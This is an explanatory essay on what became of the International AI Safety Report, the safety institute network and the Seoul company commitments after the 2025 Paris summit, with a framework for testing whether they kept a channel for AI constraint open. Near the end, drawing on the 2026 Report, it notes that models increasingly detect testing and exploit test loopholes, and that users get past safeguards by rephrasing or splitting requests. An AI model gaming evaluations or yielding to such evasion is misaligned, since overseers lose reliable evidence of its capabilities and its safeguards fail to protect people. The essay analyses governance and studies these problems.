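# What became of the International AI Safety Report, the safety institute network and the Seoul company commitments after the Paris summit

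## What did the summits create, and what changed in Paris in 2025?

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, technology companies and researchers discuss artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in May 2024, and France the third in Paris in February 2025. The first two dealt mainly with severe risks from the most advanced systems. They produced a scientific report, plans for a network of government testing bodies, and promises from companies. In Paris, the hosts shifted the focus toward investment and adoption, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement.

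### Frontier AI, evaluations and declarations

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write, program and answer scientific questions. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK Government published, sets the threshold at models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This threshold rises as models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is far below it in 2026.

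Developers cannot fully predict what such a model will be able to do, so they and some governments test it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. A safety institute is a government body that runs such tests and studies the risks, whatever its current name.

A summit declaration states political intent, so a government that signs one and then ignores it may lose some reputation but breaks no law. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the Paris text as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. A binding constraint is a legal duty or government order, with a penalty for breach, that limits what a developer may build or release, or obliges it to disclose information. None of the declarations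 and company pledges described below is a binding constraint. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to let the British safety institute test models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of them had yet to provide access.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, through deliberate misuse or systems that escape their makers' control. The meeting also started the International AI Safety Report (the Report), a scientific review of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair it, with advice from an Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the participating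 countries. A smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, joined leading developers in a plan for state-led testing, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a "legal or regulatory footing". Another suggestion was that developers might have to prove a model safe before deploying it, with certain capability levels as thresholds. The participants agreed to return to these ideas at the Korean and French summits.

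The Seoul summit was smaller. Its main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), in which sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit. A safety framework sets out how a company measures severe risks from its models and what it will do when those risks grow too large. Governments also signed a statement of intent to link their safety institutes, and in November 2024 ten institutes and offices launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). Bengio, who had an interim edition of the Report out by then, welcomed the company pledges but told Computer Weekly that they would "have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

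Governments also made a pledge in Seoul. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes their commitment to identify thresholds at which a model's risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris, which was also the deadline for the companies.

### The French agenda

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit, invited India to co-chair it, and held it on 10 and 11 February 2025. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) quotes an interview in which Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy, explained the new name. She said that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people from taking the initiative. She said the hosts chose "action" because, after two summits, they wanted to show that they were not "just meeting to meet".

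The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* divided the work into five tracks: innovation and culture, the future of work, public interest AI, global governance, and trusted AI, which included safety. The press kit credited the Bletchley summit with starting a scientific consensus and called for open technical tools and common standards as the next step. It also promised that the Paris summit would "take stock of existing voluntary safety and security commitments" by the major developers.

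The Paris summit was also larger, drawing more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, compared with about 150 people at Bletchley, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS notes that this made consensus harder but suited France's aim of attracting money. France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion, and Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion programme for Europe. The Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive within hours of her speech, according to *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025).

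### What the statement said

The closing text was the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". In the version that the Prime Minister of Canada published, it sets out six priorities:

- wider access to AI
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on work
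- environmental sustainability
- international cooperation on governance

The Paris summit's concrete products were a platform and incubator for public interest AI, an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on jobs.

One short paragraph of the statement covers safety. In it, the signatories "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They then promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", the statement's only use of the word "risks". The statement does not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control, or the thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul.

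Of the three instruments, the statement mentions only the company pledges, which it notes but does not renew. It omits the Network and the Report, which had come out about a week earlier. For scientific advice, it refers to the United Nations and reaffirms a commitment to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its list of coming "milestones" also leaves out the next summit in the series, which the Élysée announced for India as the Paris meeting closed.

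Hersey saw an earlier, stronger draft that promised "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved on the voluntary commitments", and reported that the work of the safety institutes had also been dropped from the text. Transformer's leaked draft, dated 30 January, already contains the same sentence as the final version, with the weak verb "note". The monitoring pledge had therefore been removed at least eleven days before the summit opened, so a last-minute clash in Paris cannot explain its loss. Pressure from Washington before that date might, though the two drafts don't show whether it did.

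### Who signed, and why two governments refused

The published list has 58 countries, including China, India, Japan and South Korea, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Six countries that attended Bletchley are missing: Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United States. The American and British absences mattered most for frontier AI, because those two countries hosted most of the leading developers and had the strongest government testing teams.

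The United States gave no formal reasons for not signing, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS cites reports that American officials disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Times reported during the summit that the United States had demanded a statement that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If that report is right, the United States rejected a text that left out existential risk, as it had demanded, but still mentioned the other two.

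The closest thing to an official explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech on 11 February. According to the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance began by saying that he would discuss "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, the theme of an earlier summit. He then made four points, which were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", that American AI would stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would pursue a path for AI that favoured workers.

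Vance also said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbent. This is the familiar worry that large firms use regulation to keep out small ones, and it applies directly to the Bletchley format, in which leading developers planned the testing of their own products with governments. It is a reason to check who writes a rule and whom it burdens, but it does not show whether the risks are real. Vance did not quite say that they were imaginary. He asked for international regimes that foster AI rather than strangle it, and near the end he allowed that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", but said that "focus matters".

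Britain, by contrast, said the text did too little. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that a government spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied following Washington and pointed out that Britain had signed other summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. In July 2025 Baroness Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated the explanation to the House of Lords in almost the same words and added that the government still intended to introduce AI legislation.

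Not everyone believed Britain's explanation for refusing to sign the summit statement. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* attributed the refusal partly to strategic alignment with the United States. The British complaint does fit the text, which contains nothing on national security, but the public record does not show which consideration decided the matter.

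### Where safety was still on the programme

Safety work did take place in Paris, mostly away from the main hall. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who attended, describes organisations presenting emerging security threats and company safety frameworks at hastily arranged events in hotels around the city. He says the Report was discussed in "a back room". The official programme included an exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and cybersecurity specialists were to work through crises involving AI systems, but this concerned the security of AI in use more than the dangers of frontier models.

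CSIS gives a similar but somewhat more positive account. Bengio appeared often at the side events, some of which focused on loss of human control. China announced its own body in response to calls for a Chinese safety institute, and France had announced one, INESIA, a week earlier. Many of the companies that signed in Seoul had produced documents that met their commitments by the time of the summit, but none presented a framework there, and they showed new products instead. Nothing produced for the governments' own deadline reached the summit statement.

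At an event on 9 February, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying told Bengio that the Report was "very, very long" and that she had managed the first 100 pages of a 400-page translation. Hersey took this as disparagement, but it may equally have been a fair comment on a document meant for busy officials.

### How people judged the result

Safety researchers harshly criticised the outcome. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science, said the leaked draft's failure to address catastrophic risks was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", and Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* applied his remark to the final text as well. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Euronews (2025) that the declaration was a step backwards and that its weakness had led countries not to sign. His explanation for the refusals fits Britain's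 stated reason but hardly the American one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

Before the summit Bouverot, one of its hosts, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". Macron opposed regulation less strongly than Vance, and said at the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that his closing address combined a promise to cut red tape with a call for "trustworthy AI". France got much of what it wanted in investment, attendance and China's signature, but some European officials told CSIS that the results were so thin that they were considering asking for no more summits.

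A commentary in Tech Policy Press welcomed the change. It complained that the earlier summits had pushed out almost every other concern about AI in favour of far-fetched risks, and it criticised the United States and Britain only for missing the chance to confirm the shift by signing. Critics and supporters of the outcome therefore agreed that Paris had demoted the Bletchley agenda. It is less clear that present-day harms replaced it. Claire Fernandez of the digital rights group EDRi told Hersey that the summit had "completely ignored" AI's harms to people and the environment, and Ó hÉigeartaigh also found discussion of current harms "notably muted".

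In the RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh advised giving up on steering the summits back and continuing work on severe risks through dedicated channels, with American and British testers at the centre and perhaps the Network bringing in allies. This was at least possible, because none of the three instruments needed the Paris statement to exist. The Report had a chair and a writing team, the Network's members were national bodies backed by their own governments, and the pledges belonged to the companies that had made them. But each instrument still depended on people being willing to fund, staff or honour it, and in February 2025 that willingness was visibly declining.

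## What is the claim that the summits kept a channel open, and how can it be tested?

The channel view is the claim that the summits preserved institutions that governments could later use to constrain AI development. On this view, a government that changed its mind about severe risks could still use the Report, the Network and the company pledges, regardless of what the Paris statement left out. The claim is easy to believe because it is about future use, but that also makes it hard to check.

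### The argument

The view rests on four premises:

1. Informal bodies cost little, so governments may keep them even after losing interest in severe risks.
2. While these bodies last, the people in them build up shared evidence, skill at testing models, published standards for companies, and working contacts in other capitals.
3. The political will to constrain AI may return.
4. When it does, governments can act faster or more strongly than they could have without these things.

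The first two premises are mostly matters of record, and the third is a guess about politics. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth, which compares what governments do with what they would have done otherwise.

Much of the case for the claim comes from Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a week before the Paris summit. They say the first two summits filled a gap left by broader bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations, met regularly despite having no formal structure, and pushed governments and companies to act. One meeting could set work for the next, as Seoul did with its deadline for safety frameworks. They also say that the summits strengthened safety teams inside AI companies, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on earlier summit commitments.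 The code is the memo's closest example of the fourth premise, but it gets only half a sentence and was still a draft at the time.

The memo's thirty authors include Bengio, two Google DeepMind employees, and Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit. They had first-hand knowledge of the summits, and some were assessing their own work.

Political science offers some support for keeping a barely active institution going. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, points out that an organisation with minimal operations can preserve its legal authority, institutional memory and procedures for coordination at low cost, which lets governments revive it when politics shifts. Gray's main example is the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States created in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. When the money ran out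 in the 1950s, the organisation lost its purpose, and its talks on a European free trade area failed. But the members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD.

That example supports the channel view only up to a point. It shows that a forum can lose its purpose and acquire another, but not that the old purpose returns with more force. The OECD took on new work, such as collecting data and reviewing members' policies, and none of it resembles a binding constraint on an industry.

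### What the series lacks

Velasco and colleagues acknowledged that the arrangement was fragile. Each host chose its own agenda and guests, and no permanent office kept records or tracked promises between meetings. The early hosts also had expertise in AI safety that later ones might lack. They warned in the memo that political attention could wane and the focus could drift.

The memo proposed a secretariat with a small core team that would stay from one summit to the next to preserve institutional memory. It also proposed two tracks to keep the summits focused. A core group of perhaps sixteen members, including the United States, China and the EU, would discuss the most advanced AI with the leading companies, while a wider group would discuss AI's public benefits. Three successive hosts would coordinate their agendas under a multi-year plan.

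The paper also notes that heads of government had supported the series partly because each host could shape a summit to suit national priorities, and that stricter rules might put them off. The informality that makes the series easy to maintain also makes it easy to redirect, which complicates the first premise of the channel view.

Most of these changes had still not been made a year and a half later. In *One Year Later*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) report that the series has grown and has hosts announced through 2028. Although they support the series, they say its reliance on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat limits its long-term effect on policy. They again call for two tracks, a more durable secretariat and coordinated agendas. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reports that Swiss officials preparing the 2027 summit want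 to give the series' work more continuity but had not yet settled the summit's format or scope.

### What the critics say

Some critics think the summits have survived by giving up their original purpose. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) argues that the February 2026 summit in New Delhi continued the turn taken in Paris, with "a clear move away from governance and safety toward innovation" and national AI champions. It describes "corporate capture", in which companies influence even the meaning of words such as "regulation" and "sovereignty". Meanwhile, people who work on AI ethics and safety meet at events outside the main programme, and these events have become more formal. These meetings could give some support to the view that the summits kept a channel open, since the contacts survive, but they take place at a distance from the officials who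 would have to use them.

Another worry is that the summits create an appearance of oversight. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, compare them to trade shows and warn that summit commitments "risk becoming performative", because no formal mechanism tracks them from one meeting to the next. Their main concern is that civil society groups get places on panels but little say over decisions, and they do not focus on severe risks. Their worry could apply there too, although they do not take the argument this far. A minister who can point to a scientific report, a testing institute and a list of company pledges may feel less pressure to legislate. If so, the instruments would have delayed constraint, and the first premise would be wrong about their drawbacks.

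Constraints on AI may also come from incidents and domestic politics, and owe little to the summits. In the RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that agreement among the leading AI countries might seem nearly impossible, but that a major security incident could make the risks more salient. A stronger version of this argument, which he does not make, is that a disaster or an election would create the political will and a legislature or ministry would then write the rules, with no role for the summit instruments. But his own advice relied on the American and British testers, so he expected prepared institutions to matter.

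Supporters of the channel view can accept much of this. Velasco and colleagues say that sustained political will matters more than any institutional design, and Gray says that redesigning an institution cannot replace political authorisation. The remaining disagreement is about what an existing institution adds once political will exists.

### Living, zombie and dead organisations

Counting the bodies that still exist would not settle this, because a body can exist without making much progress or even meeting. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorted 70 international economic organisations into three groups. A living organisation meets at least once a year and makes some progress toward its stated goals. A zombie still operates and meets fairly regularly, but makes less progress than expected. A dead organisation never meets and has no visible activity, though it may still exist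 in name.

Gray coded the organisations year by year, using data from 1948 to 2013. Gray used a yearbook of international organisations to judge whether each one was active, and trade among its members to measure its output. Gray compared the members' actual trade with the amount predicted by a "gravity model", which economists use to estimate how much two countries will trade from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a shared language or border. If the members met and traded at least as much as predicted, the organisation counted as alive that year. If it was active but they traded less, it counted as a zombie. If the yearbook omitted it or called it inactive, it counted as dead, however much its members traded.

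Gray classed about 52% of the organizations as alive, nearly 38% as zombies and around 10% as dead. The living ones tended to have secretariats with real authority and to be in cities where good staff would want to work. Gray estimated a city's appeal from the US State Department's hardship pay for it. These findings are associations, and trade is a rough measure because countries belong to many overlapping agreements and it is hard to tell which of them raised trade.

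Zombie organizations can recover. Gray recoded the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, from zombie to living after it met in full following the Arab Spring, for the first time in eighteen years. Zombies also often change their names in an attempt at renewal. Central American governments used three names for their integration schemes, with little change in members or mandate. The new names of the Network and the American safety institute are therefore weak evidence of either decline or recovery.

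The percentages do not apply to the summit instruments. Gray's categories cover organisations that at some point had a secretariat, an annual budget and permanent employees, but the Seoul commitments are only a set of promises. There is also no gravity model for safety, so no one can calculate how much output to expect. The distinction between whether people still meet and whether they achieve anything is still useful.

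Gray also writes that governments may need little or no formal organization when they only need to coordinate, but tend to build secretariats, with staff and budgets, for harder problems. This is a warning for informal bodies, because constraining frontier AI looks like one of the harder problems. A country or company that holds back may fall behind one that does not.

The 2026 brief replaces the three groups with four states: life, stagnation, change and decline. Gray adds that none of these states is a judgement of an organisation's value, since a stagnant organisation may be usefully dormant and a busy one may achieve little. Different parts of one organisation can also be in different states. In the Caribbean Community, some specialised agencies have clearer mandates and more capacity than the organisation above them. The summits could likewise decline while the testing institutes flourished,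 or the reverse.

### Layering, drift and conversion

Meetings and outputs can also continue while an institution's purpose changes. The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen describe four kinds of change in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010). In displacement, new rules replace the old ones. The other three leave the old rules in place, so an observer who checks only whether an instrument still exists will miss them.

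Layering means adding new rules on top of or beside old ones. People often do this when they lack the power to remove the originals. If a school system adds vouchers, for example, the neighbourhood schools remain, but the vouchers may gradually undermine them and their local funding. A safety summit whose hosts keep adding tracks on jobs, energy and investment could change in the same way.

Drift happens when the rules stay the same but conditions change. As Japan's population moved to the cities, the governing Liberal Democratic Party neglected to move parliamentary seats there, which helped it stay dominant. Frontier AI is especially prone to drift because models improve quickly. A company could follow its 2024 testing rules exactly in 2026 and still offer much less protection than it did in 2024.

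In conversion, people keep the rules but use them for a new purpose. The YMCA, for example, gradually moved from a mainly religious mission to general community work. The same would happen to a safety institute if its staff stopped testing for catastrophic misuse and used the same skills to promote national AI companies.

The likely kind of change depends on whether defenders of the existing arrangement can block changes and how much room the rules leave for interpretation. Mahoney and Thelen associate layering with strong blocking power and little room for interpretation, drift with strong blocking power and much room, and conversion with weak blocking power and much room. The summit instruments seem most exposed to conversion because their founding texts are loose and outsiders cannot stop a summit host, an institute's parent ministry or a company from reinterpreting them.

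Reinterpretation can also make an institution stronger. In 1964 the US Congress deliberately gave the new Equal Employment Opportunity Commission weak powers. Officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law broadly. On the account that Mahoney and Thelen cite, this produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. This may be the best precedent for the channel view, but those officials had a statute they could enforce in court, and the summits gave their instruments no such legal backing.

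### Four tests

The two frameworks and the premises of the channel view together suggest four tests for each instrument.

| Test | Question | Result that favours the channel view | Result that favours the critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Does it still produce reports, tests or standards? | Output holds up against its own earlier record | Meetings continue without output, or both stop |
| Mandate | Does it still address severe risks? | Severe risks remain central, under whatever name | The work moves to other goals, or its rules fall behind the models |
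| Participation | Do the states and companies that build frontier AI take part? | They send people with authority and give access to models | They leave, or take part only for show |
| Use | Does any decision rest on it? | A binding constraint draws on its evidence, testing or text | Governments act without it, or cite it as a reason not to act |

Continued activity is the easiest test to pass and the least informative, because supporters of the channel view and critics who see only an appearance of oversight both expect it. A failure is more informative, especially if its cause is clear. Money can help if governments still want the work but lack staff, but not if they no longer want it.

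On mandate, a body's work matters more than its name. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected a narrow focus on the security of the most advanced models to win American support more easily than broad regulation. An institute could therefore drop the word "safety" and still meet this criterion, as long as it kept testing models for dangerous capabilities. A body that fails the criterion can still be useful. The Economic Community of West African States would have been a poor channel for trade policy, because it achieved little on trade, its founding purpose, but it later built what Gray calls a widely respected peacekeeping system.

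A long list of members can hide poor participation, as the list of signatories did in Paris. Before that summit, the Centre for the Governance of AI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* described the series as the only AI forum to have involved both the United States and China from the start, and said that its success depended on keeping them. It also called for senior officials from both countries. Rank matters because, as Gray notes of the Caribbean Community, governments often send delegates without the authority to commit them. For companies, the equivalent question is whether they let outside testers examine their models.

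Evidence that governments used the instruments matters most, because it bears directly on the fourth premise. A mention of the Report in the preamble to a law is weak evidence. A law that requires the safety frameworks companies had promised in Seoul is stronger evidence, and an order that holds back a model because of an institute's test results is stronger still. The strength of each example also depends on whether the government would have done the same thing just as quickly without the instrument.

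Incidents make that comparison difficult. If a government reacts to an AI accident by writing a new rule from scratch, without using the summit instruments, that would favour the view that incidents and domestic politics drive government action. If it instead sends the model to an institute that already has trained testers, then the accident prompted the government to act, but the institute made the testing possible, as the channel view predicts.

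An instrument that no government has used is harder to judge, because supporters can always reply that the right moment has not come. That reply is reasonable until a government tries to constrain frontier AI by other means, after which it is much weaker.

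## Did the International AI Safety Report continue?

The Report continued, with two short updates in the autumn of 2025 and a second full edition on 3 February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Its scope also narrowed, which brought it closer to the severe risks that governments had discussed at Bletchley. The biggest loss was the backing of the United States government, which had a nominee on the panel for the 2025 edition and commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final text.

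### Who controls the text

Britain runs the Report's secretariat from its safety institute, now called the AI Security Institute, according to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, provides some of its staff. The British government says 30 nations gave the Report its mandate at Bletchley, two more than agreed to the declaration there, apparently because it counts every country it invited.

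The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out how the Report is produced. The chair has the final say on its scope, writers and wording. The Expert Advisory Panel, with one nominee from each participating government or organisation, meets at least twice per edition and comments on drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to get the panel to agree, and the chair decides if they can't. The panel then sees a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

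A government can therefore object in print but cannot veto any of the text. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the main summary line by line. This is slow and lets each government try to soften the wording, but a government that has approved a text finds it harder to disown later. The AI Report's writers are better protected from such pressure and can work faster, but no government has agreed to what they write. Both full editions carry a disclaimer to this effect.

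The procedure also bars policy recommendations. The writers may describe methods that "developers can employ and regulators can require" (Bengio, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025), but they may not advise a regulator to require them. This probably makes it easier for governments with very different policies to stay on the panel. It also means that a minister who wants to constrain AI will find evidence in the Report but no draft rules.

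Companies and government nominees commented on drafts of the 2025 edition, and the writers accepted some of their comments, so the British government's page on that edition goes too far in claiming "no industry or government influence over the content". For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts. Companies, civil society organisations, the panel and a group of senior researchers then read a combined draft. The edition was independent in that its writers decided which comments to act on.

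### From one annual report to several publications

Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition, came out in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, after about six months of work by 75 experts. Some of the experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. They also disagreed about the chances of large-scale job losses, AI-enabled attacks and loss of control. The interim edition had a page headed "Differing views", which is not listed in the contents of either full edition.

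The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, a few weeks later than planned. The number of contributors had risen to 96, and the OECD had joined the panel. The Report was already partly out of date when it appeared. The writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced test results in which its o3 model beat every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front calling one of these results a breakthrough that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

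That edition opened with a foreword by the British and French ministers responsible for AI, who promised to "maintain the momentum behind this collective effort". Less than two weeks later, the French hosts presented a summit statement that did not mention the Report. The omission seems to have made little practical difference. In February 2025, the month of the summit, Bengio appointed advisers to plan the next edition.

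To address the problem that the o3 episode points to, the writers began in October 2025 to publish "key updates", short reports on a single subject. Bengio and the lead writers of the 2026 edition, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could no longer keep up with the technology. The first update, on capabilities and what they imply for risk, appeared on 15 October, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November. One of its conclusions, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, was that many more companies had adopted risk management frameworks but that it was uncertain how well these worked in practice.

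The Report easily passes the activity test. It came out more often in the year after the Paris summit than in the year before because the old schedule wasn't meeting readers' needs.

### What changed in the second full edition

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited the second edition to "emerging risks", which they define as "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". They explain in a footnote that this excludes bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition covered. Market concentration and the gap between the few countries that do most AI research and everyone else no longer have their own sections. They added sections on human autonomy and on how societies can absorb AI-related shocks.

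| | Bengio, January 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 96 experts | More than 100 experts |
| Pages before the references | 229 | 156 |
| Risks with their own section | 13 | 8 |
| Countries with a nominee on the panel | 30 | 29 |
| Biological weapons | One company raised its rating of the risk from "low" to "medium" | Several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices |
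| Loss of control | Broad consensus that current models lacked the capabilities for it | Models still lacked them but were improving in relevant areas |
| Risk management | Nascent | Improving but insufficient |

In his foreword, Bengio says the scope is narrower because careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and because other bodies, including the United Nations scientific panel he co-chairs, now cover the wider effects of AI. That panel released a preliminary report in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The writers also cite the Bletchley Declaration in support of the narrower scope, since it singled out the risks at the frontier of AI.

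The 2026 edition of the Report dropped subjects and came closer to its original mandate than the 2025 edition had. This is surprising because the Report depends on the summits, and the Paris hosts had added subjects until safety took up one short paragraph of the statement. The 2026 edition still covers subjects other than catastrophes, including fraud, labour markets and the effects of AI companion apps on loneliness.

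The main text is also about a third shorter. The 2026 edition is 220 pages long with references and cites 1,451 works, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That is still long for a busy official, but Fu Ying's complaint in Paris about a 400-page translation would have less force now.

Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Leading systems had also reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, but still failed at simple tasks such as counting the objects in a picture. The report uses evidence published before December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

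The evidence on AI's role in cyberattacks became much firmer between the two editions. The early 2025 edition described systems that could handle tasks of low and medium difficulty, and state-sponsored groups that were exploring AI. The next edition, a year later, cited an AI agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software during a competition, and reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations. It was unclear in both editions whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

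The report found that models had become more likely to detect when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. An evaluation might therefore miss a dangerous capability that appears only after release. Safety institutes and the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul both rely on such tests. If the finding is right, test results would be a less reliable basis for a government to hold back dangerous models than they were in 2024.

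By early 2026, improved safeguards had made it harder to trick a model into giving harmful answers, but users could still succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. The International AI Safety Report says that combining several imperfect safeguards is more robust than relying on any single one. It also notes that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

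Both editions describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while one that waits may act too late. The Report is meant to ease the dilemma by showing what researchers know and where the gaps are. To help with planning, the 2026 edition adds forecasts and four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, which range from stagnation to acceleration.

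The dilemma describes the problem fairly, but it doesn't favor either regulating or waiting. A minister can cite the risk of waiting too long to support regulation, or the risk of acting too soon to oppose it. The channel view depends on the Report making action easier once a government wants to act. The Report may do that, but it also gives a reluctant government a respectable reason to hold off.

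### The American refusal

The United States was part of the Report from the start and kept its seat on the panel after the change of administration and the refusal to sign in Paris. Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce held the seat for the interim edition and the first full one. The panel list in the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report*, which officials updated on 4 July 2025, names Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the same department.

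In November 2025, Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025) still described a panel with representatives from 30 countries. Either the United States still had its seat then or nobody had changed the standard wording. The February 2026 list of nominating countries included everyone from the 2025 edition except the United States, leaving 29. Bengio said that American officials had given feedback on earlier versions but had declined to sign the final one.

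The United States withheld its name from the Report. "Sign" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the Report is not a declaration and puts no duty on anyone. The practical loss may be greatest inside the American government. According to the UK Government, panel members are expected to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", and nobody in Washington now has that job.

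The American government did not explain the decision, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's questions about it. Officials may have objected to the report's content, or the refusal may have been part of a general retreat from international bodies. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

The scope of the new edition counts a little against the first explanation. In Paris, American officials reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on diversity and the environment, but the 2026 edition had dropped its sections on bias and environmental impact. A government that disliked a few passages could also have simply asked for a footnote, because the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice that was still current in July 2025, says that the Report can record dissenting views. On the other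 hand, the Report still discusses loss of control, and The Times had reported that the United States wanted no mention of existential risk in the Paris statement. A footnote would not have been enough for a government that objected to that whole subject.

The official wording makes the American absence easy to miss. Bengio and colleagues refer to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". This is correct, since it counts 29 countries and three organisations, but it is easy to misread. BISI, for example, describes nominees from more than 30 countries alongside the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. On the chair's website, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) state in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 29 nations nominated a representative.

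Americans outside the government stayed involved. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and MIT helped write the 2026 edition. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts, as they had the year before, and were joined by OpenAI, which had not reviewed the 2025 edition.

China's government kept its seat, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing remained senior advisers. But Zhipu, the only Chinese AI developer among the company reviewers in 2025, is not on the 2026 list, and no other Chinese developer replaced it.

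The United States' refusal to endorse the Report did not delay or visibly weaken it, because the procedure gave the United States no power to do either. But most of the leading developers are in the United States, and its government, which could do the most to constrain them, no longer endorses the shared account of the risks.

### An unsettled home

Britain was supposed to host the report's secretariat only temporarily. When the first full edition came out, the government said it would keep providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". Talks at the United Nations and within the Network were to inform the choice, according to a UK Government press release. A year later no such home existed. When the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced the 2026 edition, it confirmed that the secretariat was still in the British institute.

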